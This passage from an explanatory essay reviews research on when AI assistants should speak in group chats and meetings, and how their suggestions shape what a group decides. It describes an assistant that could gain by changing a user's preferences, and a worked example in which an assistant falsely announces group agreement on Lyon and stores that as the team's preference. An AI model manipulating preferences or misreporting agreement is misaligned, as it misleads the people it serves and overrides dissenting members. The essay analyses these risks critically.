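Horvitz's formula can include Ana's objection, but the figures used so far penalize presumption only when the guess is wrong, and she may mind even when it is right. Suppose a correct guess bothers her enough to lower the value of a wanted proposal from 10 to 6. With three participants, the value of acting then falls from 1.8 to −0.3, and the value of asking falls from 2.2 to 0.1. If the follow-up message is also counted, the value of asking drops below zero, and silence is the best of the three options.

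An assistant can't easily find out how much Ana minds, since asking her would be another intrusion. A routine comparison of the two cities mostly avoids this problem, because it gives Ana no reason to think the assistant has guessed anything about her.

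## Finding the right moment to speak

Even a routine comparison of Lisbon and Vienna can come at the wrong time. If the assistant posts return times while the three colleagues are still discussing dates, nobody has a reason to read them yet. Once Ben has bought three tickets to Lisbon, the times only remind Ana of a problem she can no longer avoid. The acceptable window is between these points, when a participant would welcome the message.

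Anyone who rereads the thread the next day can see where that window opened and closed. The assistant has to decide without knowing whether Ben's next message will be about fares or about tickets he has just bought. It can't take back a message the others have read, whereas silence leaves the choice open for another turn. It should therefore wait if

q · V_later > V_now,

where V_now is the value of speaking now, V_later is the value of speaking at a better moment, and q is the probability that such a moment comes before it is too late. Suppose, for illustration, that the return times are worth 4 points now and 10 once the group is comparing cities. The assistant should wait if the chance of such a comparison is above 40%. If Ben tends to book flights without asking, the chance may be lower, and an early message is better than none.

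### When participants would have welcomed a message

A transcript doesn't show when people would have welcomed a message that nobody wrote. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the participants. The 89 people they recruited, many of them from universities, chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes. Some groups planned a trip or an event, and others discussed a research topic.

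Participants then reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that would have helped, for example about how often trains run between Boston and New York. For each message, every group member marked the best turn to insert it after, and the earliest and latest turns at which it would still be acceptable. They could also say that it should not appear. Finally, they saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

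The resulting benchmark, PITCH, contains 35 conversations, 384 messages and 1,091 judgments. Only 44 judgments rejected a message outright, so PITCH mostly tests when an assistant should post something useful rather than whether it should post.

Earlier tests often used conversations written by a model and allowed only one correct moment to speak. For example, *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes synthetic discussions that each contain a trigger for one AI contribution, and models that learn to choose between silence and speech at every turn. The judgments in PITCH suggest that allowing only one correct moment is too strict. Group members all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. One person's window of acceptable turns typically covered six or seven turns, and the part that everyone shared covered three.

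The colleagues' windows might overlap similarly. Suppose Ana would welcome a message with the return times between turn 5, when she mentions the long flights, and turn 10, just before she writes "sure". Ben would welcome it between turns 8 and 20, and Chloe between turns 3 and 12. At least one of them would welcome the message at any point between turns 3 and 20, but all three would welcome it only between turns 8 and 10.

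Participants sometimes disagreed because a message had more than one good place. Some put a suggestion about snacks where food first came up, while others put it where the group returned to the topic much later. Participants agreed more when the conversation had a clear cue for the message, such as a direct question about bus fare.

Participants also agreed more after seeing each other's answers. One participant's chosen turn fell within another group member's window 67.7% of the time beforehand and 76.1% afterwards. They may have noticed good moments they had missed, or they may have deferred to one another.

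### Models speak too early

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to post a given message. Once it chose to post, it could not change its decision. In an easier version, it could also see the next five turns, and in the easiest, it chose a turn after reading the whole transcript. People recruited online also took the live test. The table shows how often each placement suited the participants.

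| | Someone's ideal turn | Within someone's window | Within everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, live with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Outside human annotators, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the participants' windows overlapped.

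Live models posted 46.4% of messages before any participant's window had opened and 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, they posted 27% of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the same messages 49% of the way through. Seeing five more turns helped little, probably because the early messages were, on average, about 15 turns from the nearest ideal turn.

The outside annotators made the same mistake somewhat less often, posting 39.7% of messages too early. This comparison is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues give the number of usable human placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, and with either number, the gap between 23.7% and 19.0% could be due to chance. They also offered the annotators a bonus for placing a message inside a window, and they removed annotators who chose the first available turns regardless of the conversation. Removing them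 was sensible, but it excluded some premature placements from the human figures. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, matched someone's ideal turn 32.8% of the time, more often than the annotators did.

### Why relevance is a poor reason to speak now

To see why the models spoke when they did, Wang and colleagues had another model classify 4,349 of the models' justifications. In 92.8% of them, the only reason given was that the message fitted the conversation. Only 7.0% included a claim that this was the right moment to speak, and 0.14% included explicit consideration of waiting.

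Return times become relevant as soon as Ben types "Lisbon" and stay relevant until someone books, so the assistant can't use relevance to choose a turn within that period. It would have a reason to speak at a particular turn if, for example, Ben had just asked "Lisbon then?" and Ana was about to answer.

The 0.14% figure probably understates how often models consider waiting, because the classifier was run only on decisions to speak, which excludes turns where a model considered waiting and then answered no. Models were also asked only whether to insert the message now, and the instructions didn't mention that a later turn might be better. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other prompts to find out how much the instructions affect the result.

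The live test also makes early errors likely because a model's first yes is final. Suppose the first acceptable turn is turn 26 and a model wrongly answers yes at 2.5% of the turns before it. The model would then post too early in 1 − 0.975^25 = 47% of conversations. Requiring two yeses in a row would reduce this to about 1.5% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a model that finds a message relevant at one turn will usually find it relevant at the next.

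The models were also given a finished message at the first turn, which a participant had written with the whole conversation in mind. An assistant in a real channel would usually write a message only after noticing a need for it, so it might be less likely to speak early.

The participants knew how the conversation had turned out when they chose a turn, so a live model has to anticipate preferences that people formed with hindsight. Nobody received the messages during the conversation, so PITCH can't show whether they would have improved the discussion. A message about return times at turn 8, for example, could change everything the group writes from turn 9 on. PITCH also tests each message separately, although people who have just read two interventions may be less willing to read a third.

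The groups were small, English-speaking and fairly equal in status, and their members were willing to write down what would have helped them. Ana might not be willing, because if she marked the return times as urgent and Ben saw her answer, he might ask why.

### Taking the floor

In a group chat, an assistant has to decide at every moment whether to contribute, as *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out. Each message is complete when it appears, so the assistant doesn't have to work out whether anyone has finished. In a spoken conversation, it must also get the floor, meaning the recognized right to continue speaking.

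Silence is an unreliable sign that the floor is free. According to *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), pauses within one person's turn and gaps between speakers overlap in length, so elapsed time can't distinguish them. If Ben asks "Lisbon then?" and Ana is quiet for two seconds, she may have nothing to say, or she may be about to bring up Vienna. An assistant that speaks then could keep her from mentioning it.

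*Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026) proposes two steps for predicting turn-taking. A broad scan picks out moments when the speaker might change, and a more careful process evaluates only those moments, using the sound, the words and who else might speak. This helps identify when an assistant could enter the conversation, but it doesn't address whether the assistant has something worth saying.

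Others also can't easily talk while an assistant is speaking, and at 150 words a minute, a 25-word remark lasts ten seconds. In chat, people can skip a message or read it later. A chat assistant can also attach a late answer to the message it concerns, whereas a late spoken answer makes everyone return to the old topic.

The assistant also has to recognize speech before it can interpret it. Mishearing "home by seven" as "home by eleven" would reverse the evidence about Ana. *MP-Bench* (2026) reports that nearly all the voice agents it tested performed at or below chance in a turn-based game where they had to infer whose turn it was. Several of them exceeded 90% in discussions with more explicit cues. A text model that received transcripts labelled by speaker did almost perfectly in both. The voice agents seem mainly to have had trouble using information about who was speaking, which also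 led them to speak when nobody had addressed them.

### How Jarvis waits for people to correct themselves

*Jarvis* (Hiraki et al., 2026) describes a spoken assistant that needs a stronger reason to speak than relevance. The assistant reads a document that the group has shared, then joins their Zoom meeting as a visible participant. It speaks when someone misstates a fact in the document or needs one that nobody supplies.

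1. A monitor, which is a prompted language model, checks each turn for a false claim, a missing fact or a statement wrongly attributed to the document. It names the point at issue and cites the sentences that settle it.
2. A self-repair check looks for signs that the participants have already fixed the problem. Ordinary program code confirms that the correct value appears in the last three turns.
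3. A gate keeps a list of open problems. By default it lets Jarvis speak only after the monitor has flagged the same problem twice and nobody has resolved it. After an intervention or a correction, the gate blocks that problem for six turns.
4. A language model writes a reply from the cited sentences, with at most 25 words for a correction. Jarvis discards the reply if it can't link it to a sentence in the document.
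5. Jarvis holds the reply until it detects two seconds of silence. If someone talks for half a second while it is speaking, it stops.

Jarvis's behavior after an interruption depends on how much people have heard. It starts again if it had spoken for less than two seconds, resumes at the interrupted sentence if it had spoken for two to five seconds, and drops the rest if it had spoken for longer than that.

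A fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, monitors the conversation, looks for self-repairs and writes the replies, while fixed rules control the gate and the timing of speech. To test the decisions without live audio, Oh and colleagues generated discussions between two simulated researchers about 180 research papers. They planted 24 events in each discussion, 4,320 in total. The table shows how often Jarvis correctly chose to speak or stay silent in four kinds of event.

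| Event | Right choice | Jarvis made it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers a question that the paper answers | Speak | 91% |
| Nobody corrects a false claim | Speak | 77% |
| The speaker corrects their own false claim | Stay silent | 97% |
| Another participant answers the question | Stay silent | 97% |

When Jarvis spoke about an open question or an uncorrected claim, it was at least partly correct about 95% to 97% of the time. Most of the false claims it missed were facts taken from a different paper, which it could not look up.

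Waiting made a large difference. Without the gate's delay and the self-repair check, Jarvis spoke in 80% of the self-correction events before the participants could correct themselves.

Choosing when to speak may be harder in real conversations. In the published examples, the simulated speakers repeat a false figure only when nobody is going to correct it. The repetition gives the monitor a second chance to flag the problem, but real people won't always repeat the error. Simulated conversations are also much less vague than real ones.

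### Jarvis in live meetings

The live study is therefore more informative. In 14 Zoom sessions, 23 people discussed a research paper in groups of two or three, with a member of the research team leading. The leader deliberately made mistakes scripted on prepared cards, and participants made some of their own.

Jarvis produced 164 interventions, 85% of them within two turns of the problem. All but one were at least partly correct, and the incorrect one never played. The table shows who dealt with each problem first.

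| Problem | Total | Jarvis | A participant | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Participants' own error | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Question or missing fact | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

Jarvis responded to participants' own errors about as often as to planted ones (59% and 62%), which suggests that the planted errors weren't unusually easy to catch. It still missed about 40% of errors of both kinds, so its silence didn't prove that a statement was true. Oh and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the monitor and some to transcription, which is least reliable for the names and numbers that Jarvis needs most.

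Jarvis could also speak too late for the group even when the system counted the intervention as on time. In one session, the group had moved from streaming protocols to a survey by the time Jarvis spoke, but it explained the protocols anyway. It had no way to detect that the topic had changed.

### Raising a hand

In a spoken meeting, an assistant can ask for a turn as a compromise between interrupting and staying quiet. In some parts of each session, Jarvis raised its Zoom hand and spoke only after the leader said "Go ahead, agent." If nobody called on it within a minute, it dropped the remark. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that people who helped design a different meeting assistant similarly wanted it to ask questions before it intervened.

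Participants rated Jarvis as less intrusive when it raised its hand than when it spoke directly, scoring it 4.70 out of 5 compared with 3.57. They rated the two versions about equally for speaking at an appropriate moment. The hand-raising version always came second, so participants were also more used to Jarvis by then. Ten participants preferred the raised hand, 5 preferred direct speech and 8 said it depended.

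The raised hand caused delays. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds because the leader let people finish first. In ten cases, mostly during such waits, somebody stated the fact before Jarvis played it. Jarvis showed its pending answer on screen, and some participants read it and said it themselves, so the group got the information without Jarvis speaking.

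Raising a hand also lets the group decide whether to hear a correction. One participant described being corrected "over and over" as a little embarrassing. But whoever calls on the assistant decides for the whole group. If Ben says "go ahead" and the assistant mentions that someone may need an early flight, Ana has had no say in whether it came up.

Oh and colleagues also varied how many detections Jarvis needed before it spoke. It intervened 40 times when one detection was enough and 20 times when it needed three. The ratings showed no clear preference for either setting, so the study doesn't identify a best delay.

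### Facts that a document can settle

Jarvis has an advantage over Ana's assistant because it can check statements against the shared document. If the three colleagues gave it their manager's email, it could correct Ben when he said the budget was 3,000 euros. Given a timetable, it could tell them when the Lisbon flight lands. Ana's reason for mentioning the long flights wouldn't be in any document they would share, so Jarvis avoids the harder task of inferring her goal.

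Its rule against unsourced remarks would protect Ana from a guess about her Friday, since Jarvis would have no sentence to cite for it. Waiting for a second detection might not help her, though. People who believe a false figure often repeat it, so the monitor can detect it again. Ana may hint at her problem only once, and an assistant that waits for another hint may not speak before she writes "sure".

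### An agent that volunteers information

Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, measured whether information volunteered by an agent led to better decisions. Groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes in a text chat to forecast each game, and half of the groups had an agent that searched the web for facts they seemed to lack. The agent weighed how urgently the group needed information against how much conversation had passed since its last message, so it answered a direct question sooner than it offered a fact that was merely interesting.

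With the agent, groups picked the winner in 42 of 55 clear forecasts, compared with 33 of 55 without it. Their average error, which also reflected the winning margin, was 25% lower. The agent made no significant difference when groups forecast total runs. Schumann and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little about run totals to use the information, but the difference between the agent's effects on the two tasks fell just short of statistical significance.

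In surveys after the sessions, 82% of respondents said the agent's contributions were timely. This is weak evidence about timing because nobody saw the same agent speak earlier, later or less often. The groups also had a deadline and an obvious need for statistics. The agent wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, nearly as many as an average member, which would probably be far too many in a work channel.

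Three of the four authors work at Unanimous AI, which makes both the chat platform and the agent. The paper also cites a patent document that names two of them as inventors. These interests don't invalidate the results, particularly since the researchers assigned the agent to groups at random, but an independent team should repeat the test.

### Letting a person choose the moment

An assistant can also make a suggestion privately to one participant and let her choose when to speak. *ChatMuse* (Zhou, Frangi et al., 2026) tested this in face-to-face conversations with 18 people in six groups. One member of each group wore a headset that displayed private suggestions, such as background facts or an example of what to say. The system decided whether to offer help based on what people said, the emotion in their voices and where they were looking.

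The assistant offered help at about 88% to 90% of its decision points. That rate would be intolerable if everyone had to listen, but the wearers could ignore what they saw. One wearer already had a remark ready and was only looking for a good time to say it. Wearers disagreed about the rate. One found the suggestions changed too often, and another worried when none appeared.

Private suggestions still take up attention. A suggestion of the maximum length, 50 words, takes almost 13 seconds to read at the speed Zhou and colleagues assumed, 238 words a minute. The conversation may have moved on by then. Most of the other group members said they could barely tell when the wearer had help, but some noticed abrupt changes of topic, and one thought the wearer sounded less genuine.

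The study had so few groups that it is better evidence of how people experience private help than of how much that help improves a conversation. Private help has a clear attraction for Ana, because if the assistant showed only her the return times from both cities, she could choose whether to mention them when Ben asked "Lisbon then?"

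## How the assistant's contributions change what the group wants

Unlike Ana, who knows what she needs even if the assistant has to guess it, Chloe doesn't yet know what she wants from the meeting. Anything the assistant posts may therefore influence what she ends up wanting. The standard assistance game leaves out this influence because it treats the person's goal as fixed before the first message.

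### Preferences that form during the choice

People often work out what they prefer only when someone asks them. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite answers. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where players considered pairs of bets such as these:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
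- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets win 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

This inconsistency can cost a player money. Suppose she values the long shot at 20 chips and the safer bet at 10, but would rather play the safer one. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 20 chips, trade her the safer bet for it, and then buy the safer bet back for 10. She has lost 10 chips without playing either bet.

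The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by testing thirteen possible explanations, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, later researchers finally eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those conditions are absent when a team picks a city once a year.

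One cause is that people who have to answer with an amount of money focus more on the amounts on offer. With non-cash prizes such as a week of free films or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. An assistant that asks Chloe how much extra she would pay for Lisbon may therefore get a different ranking than one that asks which city she would rather visit.

People do have some firm preferences. Ana's need to be home on Friday existed before anyone asked about it. Chloe is more like the gamblers, who chose between two casino bets that were equally good on average. Few people have a settled opinion about such bets. In a later book, *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people sometimes build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. In a group chat, those cues include the assistant's latest message.

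### Acting before the goal is complete

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that AI assistants treat users' goals as complete when they often aren't. The title refers to the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep, and the broom keeps going until the room floods.

People phrase vague goals as instructions because they like quick results, they don't know what other kinds of help they could ask for, and much of what they want is hard to put into words. A model trained to follow instructions then fills in the gaps and delivers something that looks finished. The user never makes the decisions through which she would have worked out what she wanted.

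Suppose Chloe asks for a draft agenda, and the assistant returns two and a half days of work sessions before she has decided what the meeting is for. Jo and colleagues call this premature execution. The draft may then anchor her, so that she adjusts it instead of considering a free afternoon. She may also feel false satisfaction if she is pleased with the draft on Tuesday but regrets a week after the meeting that the three of them hardly talked.

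Clarifying questions don't necessarily help because, like the assistance game, they are often based on the assumption that the goal already exists and only some details are missing. Jo and colleagues tried two systems designed to improve on ordinary instruction-following, CollabLLM and STaR-GATE. In the examples they compared, CollabLLM often produced polished answers too early, and STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions. Jo and colleagues didn't count errors, so the comparison doesn't show how common these failures are.

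Their remedy is to match the help to how far the user's thinking has progressed.

1. The assistant identifies the kind of task and the stages people usually go through when they do it.
2. It estimates which stage the user has reached.
3. It chooses an action that suits that stage. Early on, it might ask questions or set out competing ideas, and later it might write a draft.
4. It shows the user which stage it has assumed, lets her go back, and repeats the process.

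If the assistant is unsure of the stage, it can ask for more context. Jo and colleagues propose that it minimize E[M] + λC, where M is the harm from a response that misjudges what the user needs, C is the burden of gathering more context, and λ is the weight the developer gives to that burden.

Nobody has tested the remedy as a whole, and its second step is harder in a group. Ben has reached the stage of booking hotels, while Chloe hasn't decided what the meeting is for. An assistant that assigned one stage to the whole thread would be wrong about at least one of them. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that some users won't welcome being slowed down, and that deciding when to do it anyway raises concerns about paternalism.

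### When helping becomes steering

An assistant that followed this advice might ask Chloe, "Would you like long working days, or time for the three of you to get to know each other?" The question could help her think, but it leaves out other answers, such as a shorter meeting, and she may pay more attention to whichever option comes first. Her approval afterwards wouldn't show whether the assistant had helped or steered her.

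A better test is whether Chloe would have reached the same goal if the assistant had presented the same options differently. Suppose people in her position choose long working days 80% of the time when the assistant mentions them first, and 30% of the time when it mentions them second. The order tells them nothing about the meeting, so the assistant is largely choosing for them. If the figure is about 60% in both cases, the order of the options didn't decide the answer, though the question may still have prompted them to think.

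This differs from the case where someone comes to prefer Vienna because of the return times, which are a reason she can examine and reject. An assistant can't test both orders on Chloe, but a developer could randomize the order across many groups.

Jo and colleagues suggest measuring anchoring by how closely the final result resembles the assistant's early suggestions. That measure would not distinguish between suggestions adopted because they were good and those adopted because the assistant pushed them. A group that adopted the first idea after carefully comparing four cities would score the same as one that adopted it without thinking.

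An assistant can also have an incentive to change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual model of decision-making so that the assistant's actions can change the person's reward function. Suppose the assistant plans working days well and social time poorly, so that Chloe would rate the result 9 if she wanted working days and 6 if she wanted social time. An assistant that maximizes her final rating gains 3 points by getting her to want working days.

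Forbidding all influence wouldn't work well either. It would stop the assistant from asking Chloe what the meeting was for, and Ben's opinions would still influence her. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or make the assistant impractically cautious. With Chloe, the safest approach is probably to offer reasons and several possibilities, and to wait to make a recommendation until she has a view.

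### When the group changes the suggestion

People also change what the assistant proposes. Ben might take a comparison of two cities as a recommendation of Lisbon, or the group might ignore it. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, describe this with a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent sees a state, chooses an action, which takes effect as chosen, and receives a reward. The modified version adds a step in which the action can be changed before it takes effect.

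1. The state s is the conversation so far.
2. The assistant chooses an intended message a′ with probability π^I(a′ | s).
3. The collaborators accept, reinterpret or ignore it. The probability that it has the effect of action a is π^C(a | s, a′).
4. The conversation continues from a, which may differ from what the assistant intended.

The probability of each effective action is therefore

P_A(a | s, π^I) = Σ_a′ π^I(a′ | s) · π^C(a | s, a′).

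Suppose that proposing Vienna is worth 10 points if the group acts on it, but the group would do so only 20% of the time. Listing the return times is worth 6 points if the group uses the list, which it would do 60% of the time. If an ignored message is worth nothing, the proposal is worth 2 points on average and the list 3.6. An assistant that assumed the group always acted on its messages would choose the proposal.

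Two common training methods, DPO and IPO, teach a model from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Nath and colleagues prove that the policies these methods aim for have the form

π^I(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′) / β),

where β controls how random the choice is. Q is the expected value of a message if it takes effect unchanged, so the guarantee that the policy is optimal holds only if the collaborators don't modify the message. Losing that guarantee doesn't mean that the assistant will do badly, which is why the experiments matter.

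### Slowing a group down

The assistants in those experiments look for moments when collaborators hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task, which an earlier paper, *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025), calls a frictive state. They then prompt the collaborators to reconsider their assumptions rather than supplying answers.

One task uses four cards showing D, A, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number behind it. The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 can break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. If an assistant suggests the 7 without explaining why the 4 is useless, the group may choose A, 4 and 7 and get the answer wrong.

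To create training data, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the assistant and the group. At each turn, it generated several possible interventions, replied to each as the group, and scored each intervention from 1 to 10 for how much it helped. The highest- and lowest-scoring interventions became a training pair. The researchers then swapped letters and numbers to create more examples, which gave them 68,618 pairs for the card task.

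They used this material to train versions of Llama 3 8B in six ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and behaviour cloning trained the model to imitate good interventions. PPO used a reward model's scores, while DPO, IPO and FAAF, the method from the earlier paper, used the pairs. FAAF compared the two messages in each pair both with and without a description of the group's disagreement.

Each assistant then took part in 50 simulated discussions of ten turns. In a second condition, the researchers told the collaborators to acknowledge the assistant's message but not to act on it. In the table, "solved" is how often the collaborators reached the right answer, and "common ground" is the share of 16 possible statements about the task that they agreed on, averaged over the discussion.

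| Training method | Solved, ordinary | Solved, advice ignored | Common ground, ordinary | Common ground, advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 18.0% | 18.1% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% | 47.4% | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 20.9% | 20.1% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 20.1% | 19.6% |

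FAAF led to the most correct answers in both conditions, although its groups agreed on slightly less than DPO's. In a second task, three participants worked out the weights of five blocks. Rewarding agreement alone would have favoured DPO in the ordinary condition, where its groups ended with 5.7 agreed statements and FAAF's with 5.1. But on average, 16.6% of the statements DPO's groups agreed on were wrong, compared with 7.1% for FAAF's.

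The results support the theory less clearly than they support FAAF. DPO and IPO solved slightly more card problems when collaborators ignored the advice, although their scores with partial credit fell (from 83.1% to 79.4% for DPO). FAAF was also ahead when nobody had told the collaborators to ignore the advice. FAAF's training formula has no term for how collaborators change a message, so the theorem doesn't explain why FAAF did better.

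OpenAI models played all the collaborators. The instruction to acknowledge advice without following it resembles the human habit of writing "good point" and carrying on as before. But real people can hide disagreement in other ways too, and when a group is choosing a city, there is no correct answer to reveal that someone only pretended to agree.

### Lyon

A polite "good point" does little harm if everyone then ignores the assistant's advice, but it does more if the assistant counts the remark as a preference. Suppose the assistant proposes Lyon as a compromise between Lisbon and Vienna. None of the three participants has mentioned Lyon, and the flight home would get Ana in at nine on Friday, which is still too late for her.

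1. Ben prefers Lisbon but doesn't want to seem stubborn, so he writes "Lyon works". Chloe has no opinion and adds a thumbs-up.
2. Ana now thinks that the other two want Lyon, and writes "sure".
3. The assistant counts three votes and posts, "Great, everyone is happy with Lyon." Nobody contradicts it.
4. It saves a note that the team likes Lyon. The next time the team plans a meeting, it suggests Lyon first.

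*From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) warns that an agent creates false common ground when it confirms apparent agreement without checking it. In this example, the assistant's summary also makes it harder for Ana to object, because she would now be contradicting everyone.

The size of the error depends on how the assistant interprets "sure". Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with a 30% chance that Lyon suits Ana. She might suggest Lyon herself 40% of the time if it suited her and 2% of the time if it didn't, so her suggesting it would raise the probability to 90%. But she might answer "sure" to somebody else's suggestion of Lyon 90% of the time if it suited her and 70% of the time if it didn't, so that reply raises the probability only to 36%.

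An assistant that treats Ana's "sure" as if she had proposed Lyon therefore estimates a 90% probability that she wants Lyon, instead of 36%. If it also counts her silence after its summary as a second proposal, its estimate rises to 99%. An assistant that leaves its own message out of the evidence, as CLIPS leaves out its own actions, still has to allow for how readily Ana agrees to things she doesn't want.

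Chloe's case complicates the correction because she may come to want Lyon after a day of looking at photographs. The assistant's estimate of her preference would then be right, but only because its suggestion helped create that preference.

### Sharing more information

A group might resist an early suggestion if its members shared more of what they know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could get people to share more. They assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups. In each group, five people had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event.

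There were ten facts about each city. Each favourable fact added a point to the city's score and each unfavourable fact subtracted one, so Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each participant saw only some of the facts, chosen so that Myloria looked best to everyone. The group could discover Eldoron's advantage only by sharing the facts each member had seen.

Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and some had an untrained human facilitator. GPT-4o facilitated the rest, posting every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities.

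Groups with GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 possible facts than groups with no facilitator, but they didn't make better decisions. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator.

| Facilitation | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups that would have chosen it by scoring the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
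| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The differences within each column could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the first column puts GPT-4o's effect between a loss of about 23 percentage points and a gain of about 7, so a large improvement is unlikely.

Many groups had shared enough information to choose Eldoron but still picked another city. Facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that first impressions affected how people used what they heard later. By the same reasoning, if Lyon is already the favourite, posting the return times may not be enough to change the outcome.

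GPT-4o also addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some people appreciated the reminder, but one felt "singled out".

### Interrupting early agreement

A second experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a similar task, choosing the best of three job candidates. Whenever someone posted, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 and made the highest-scoring one if its score was above 70. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Like GPT-4o in the other study, it didn't know which candidate was best.

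All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with the assistant, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it. With the assistant, that rate was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

This is the best available evidence for offering alternatives before a group settles, but it is indirect. Most participants received summaries as well as a counterargument, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A group also counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the assistant more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, right or wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter. That helps when the majority is right, but may not in a case like Ana's, where the dissenter has a good reason.

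Córdova and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the design of their interventions. Their task may also have been easier. Their participants started with different favourites, so an alternative to the leading candidate usually had a supporter in the group, whereas everyone in the city experiment had reason to favour Myloria. None of the three colleagues initially favoured Lyon, so at least two other cities have supporters if the assistant asks for alternatives.

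Offering several options from the start would be simpler than arguing against one later. If the assistant had listed Lyon alongside Vienna and Prague, a bare "sure" wouldn't have answered the question, and Ana could have picked a city without rejecting anyone's proposal. Neither experiment tested such a list. The casino results are another reason for caution, since how a question is asked can change the answer.

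### Private opinions and later checks

The assistant could also ask each person privately for their view before it suggests anything. Ana wouldn't yet know what the others wanted, so she would have less reason to go along with them, and the assistant would have a record of views that its suggestion hadn't influenced. The Habermas Machine collects opinions this way, but its tests compared whole systems and didn't isolate the effect of privacy.

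Córdova and colleagues had every participant, in groups with and without an assistant, submit a private choice before the discussion. This step therefore can't explain the difference between the two kinds of group, and two-thirds of the unassisted groups failed despite it. Alsobay and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, more structured stages such as ranking the options or using a version of the Delphi method, a formal procedure for group decisions. Stating a view early could backfire if people then defend it against new facts. Asking what each person needs, instead of which city they favour, might reduce that risk.

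A later private check could catch a false agreement, provided it came before Ben bought the tickets. Suppose that Ana would confirm Lyon in private 95% of the time if it suited her and 15% of the time if it didn't. A yes would raise the probability that Lyon suits her from 36% to 78%, and a no would lower it to 3%. Both answers are far more informative than her "sure" in the channel, as long as she trusts the assistant to keep them private.

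Participants may dislike this secrecy. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, people rated the assistant that wrote to the whole group higher than the one that sent private messages on all eight questions, and the difference was significant on seven. Some of those who received private messages disliked that everyone saw something different.

The direct evidence for later checks is even weaker. Jo and colleagues propose measuring how much a user's satisfaction falls between the end of a conversation and a later date, but note that developers rarely have such data. FAAF's results suggest that prompting people to reconsider can improve their answers, but those results come only from simulations.

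One safeguard is for the assistant to record who suggested an idea, which requires nothing from the participants. After the conversation about Lyon, it could save "I suggested Lyon and nobody objected" instead of "the team likes Lyon". The next time it plans a meeting, it would have no reason to treat its own idea as the team's.
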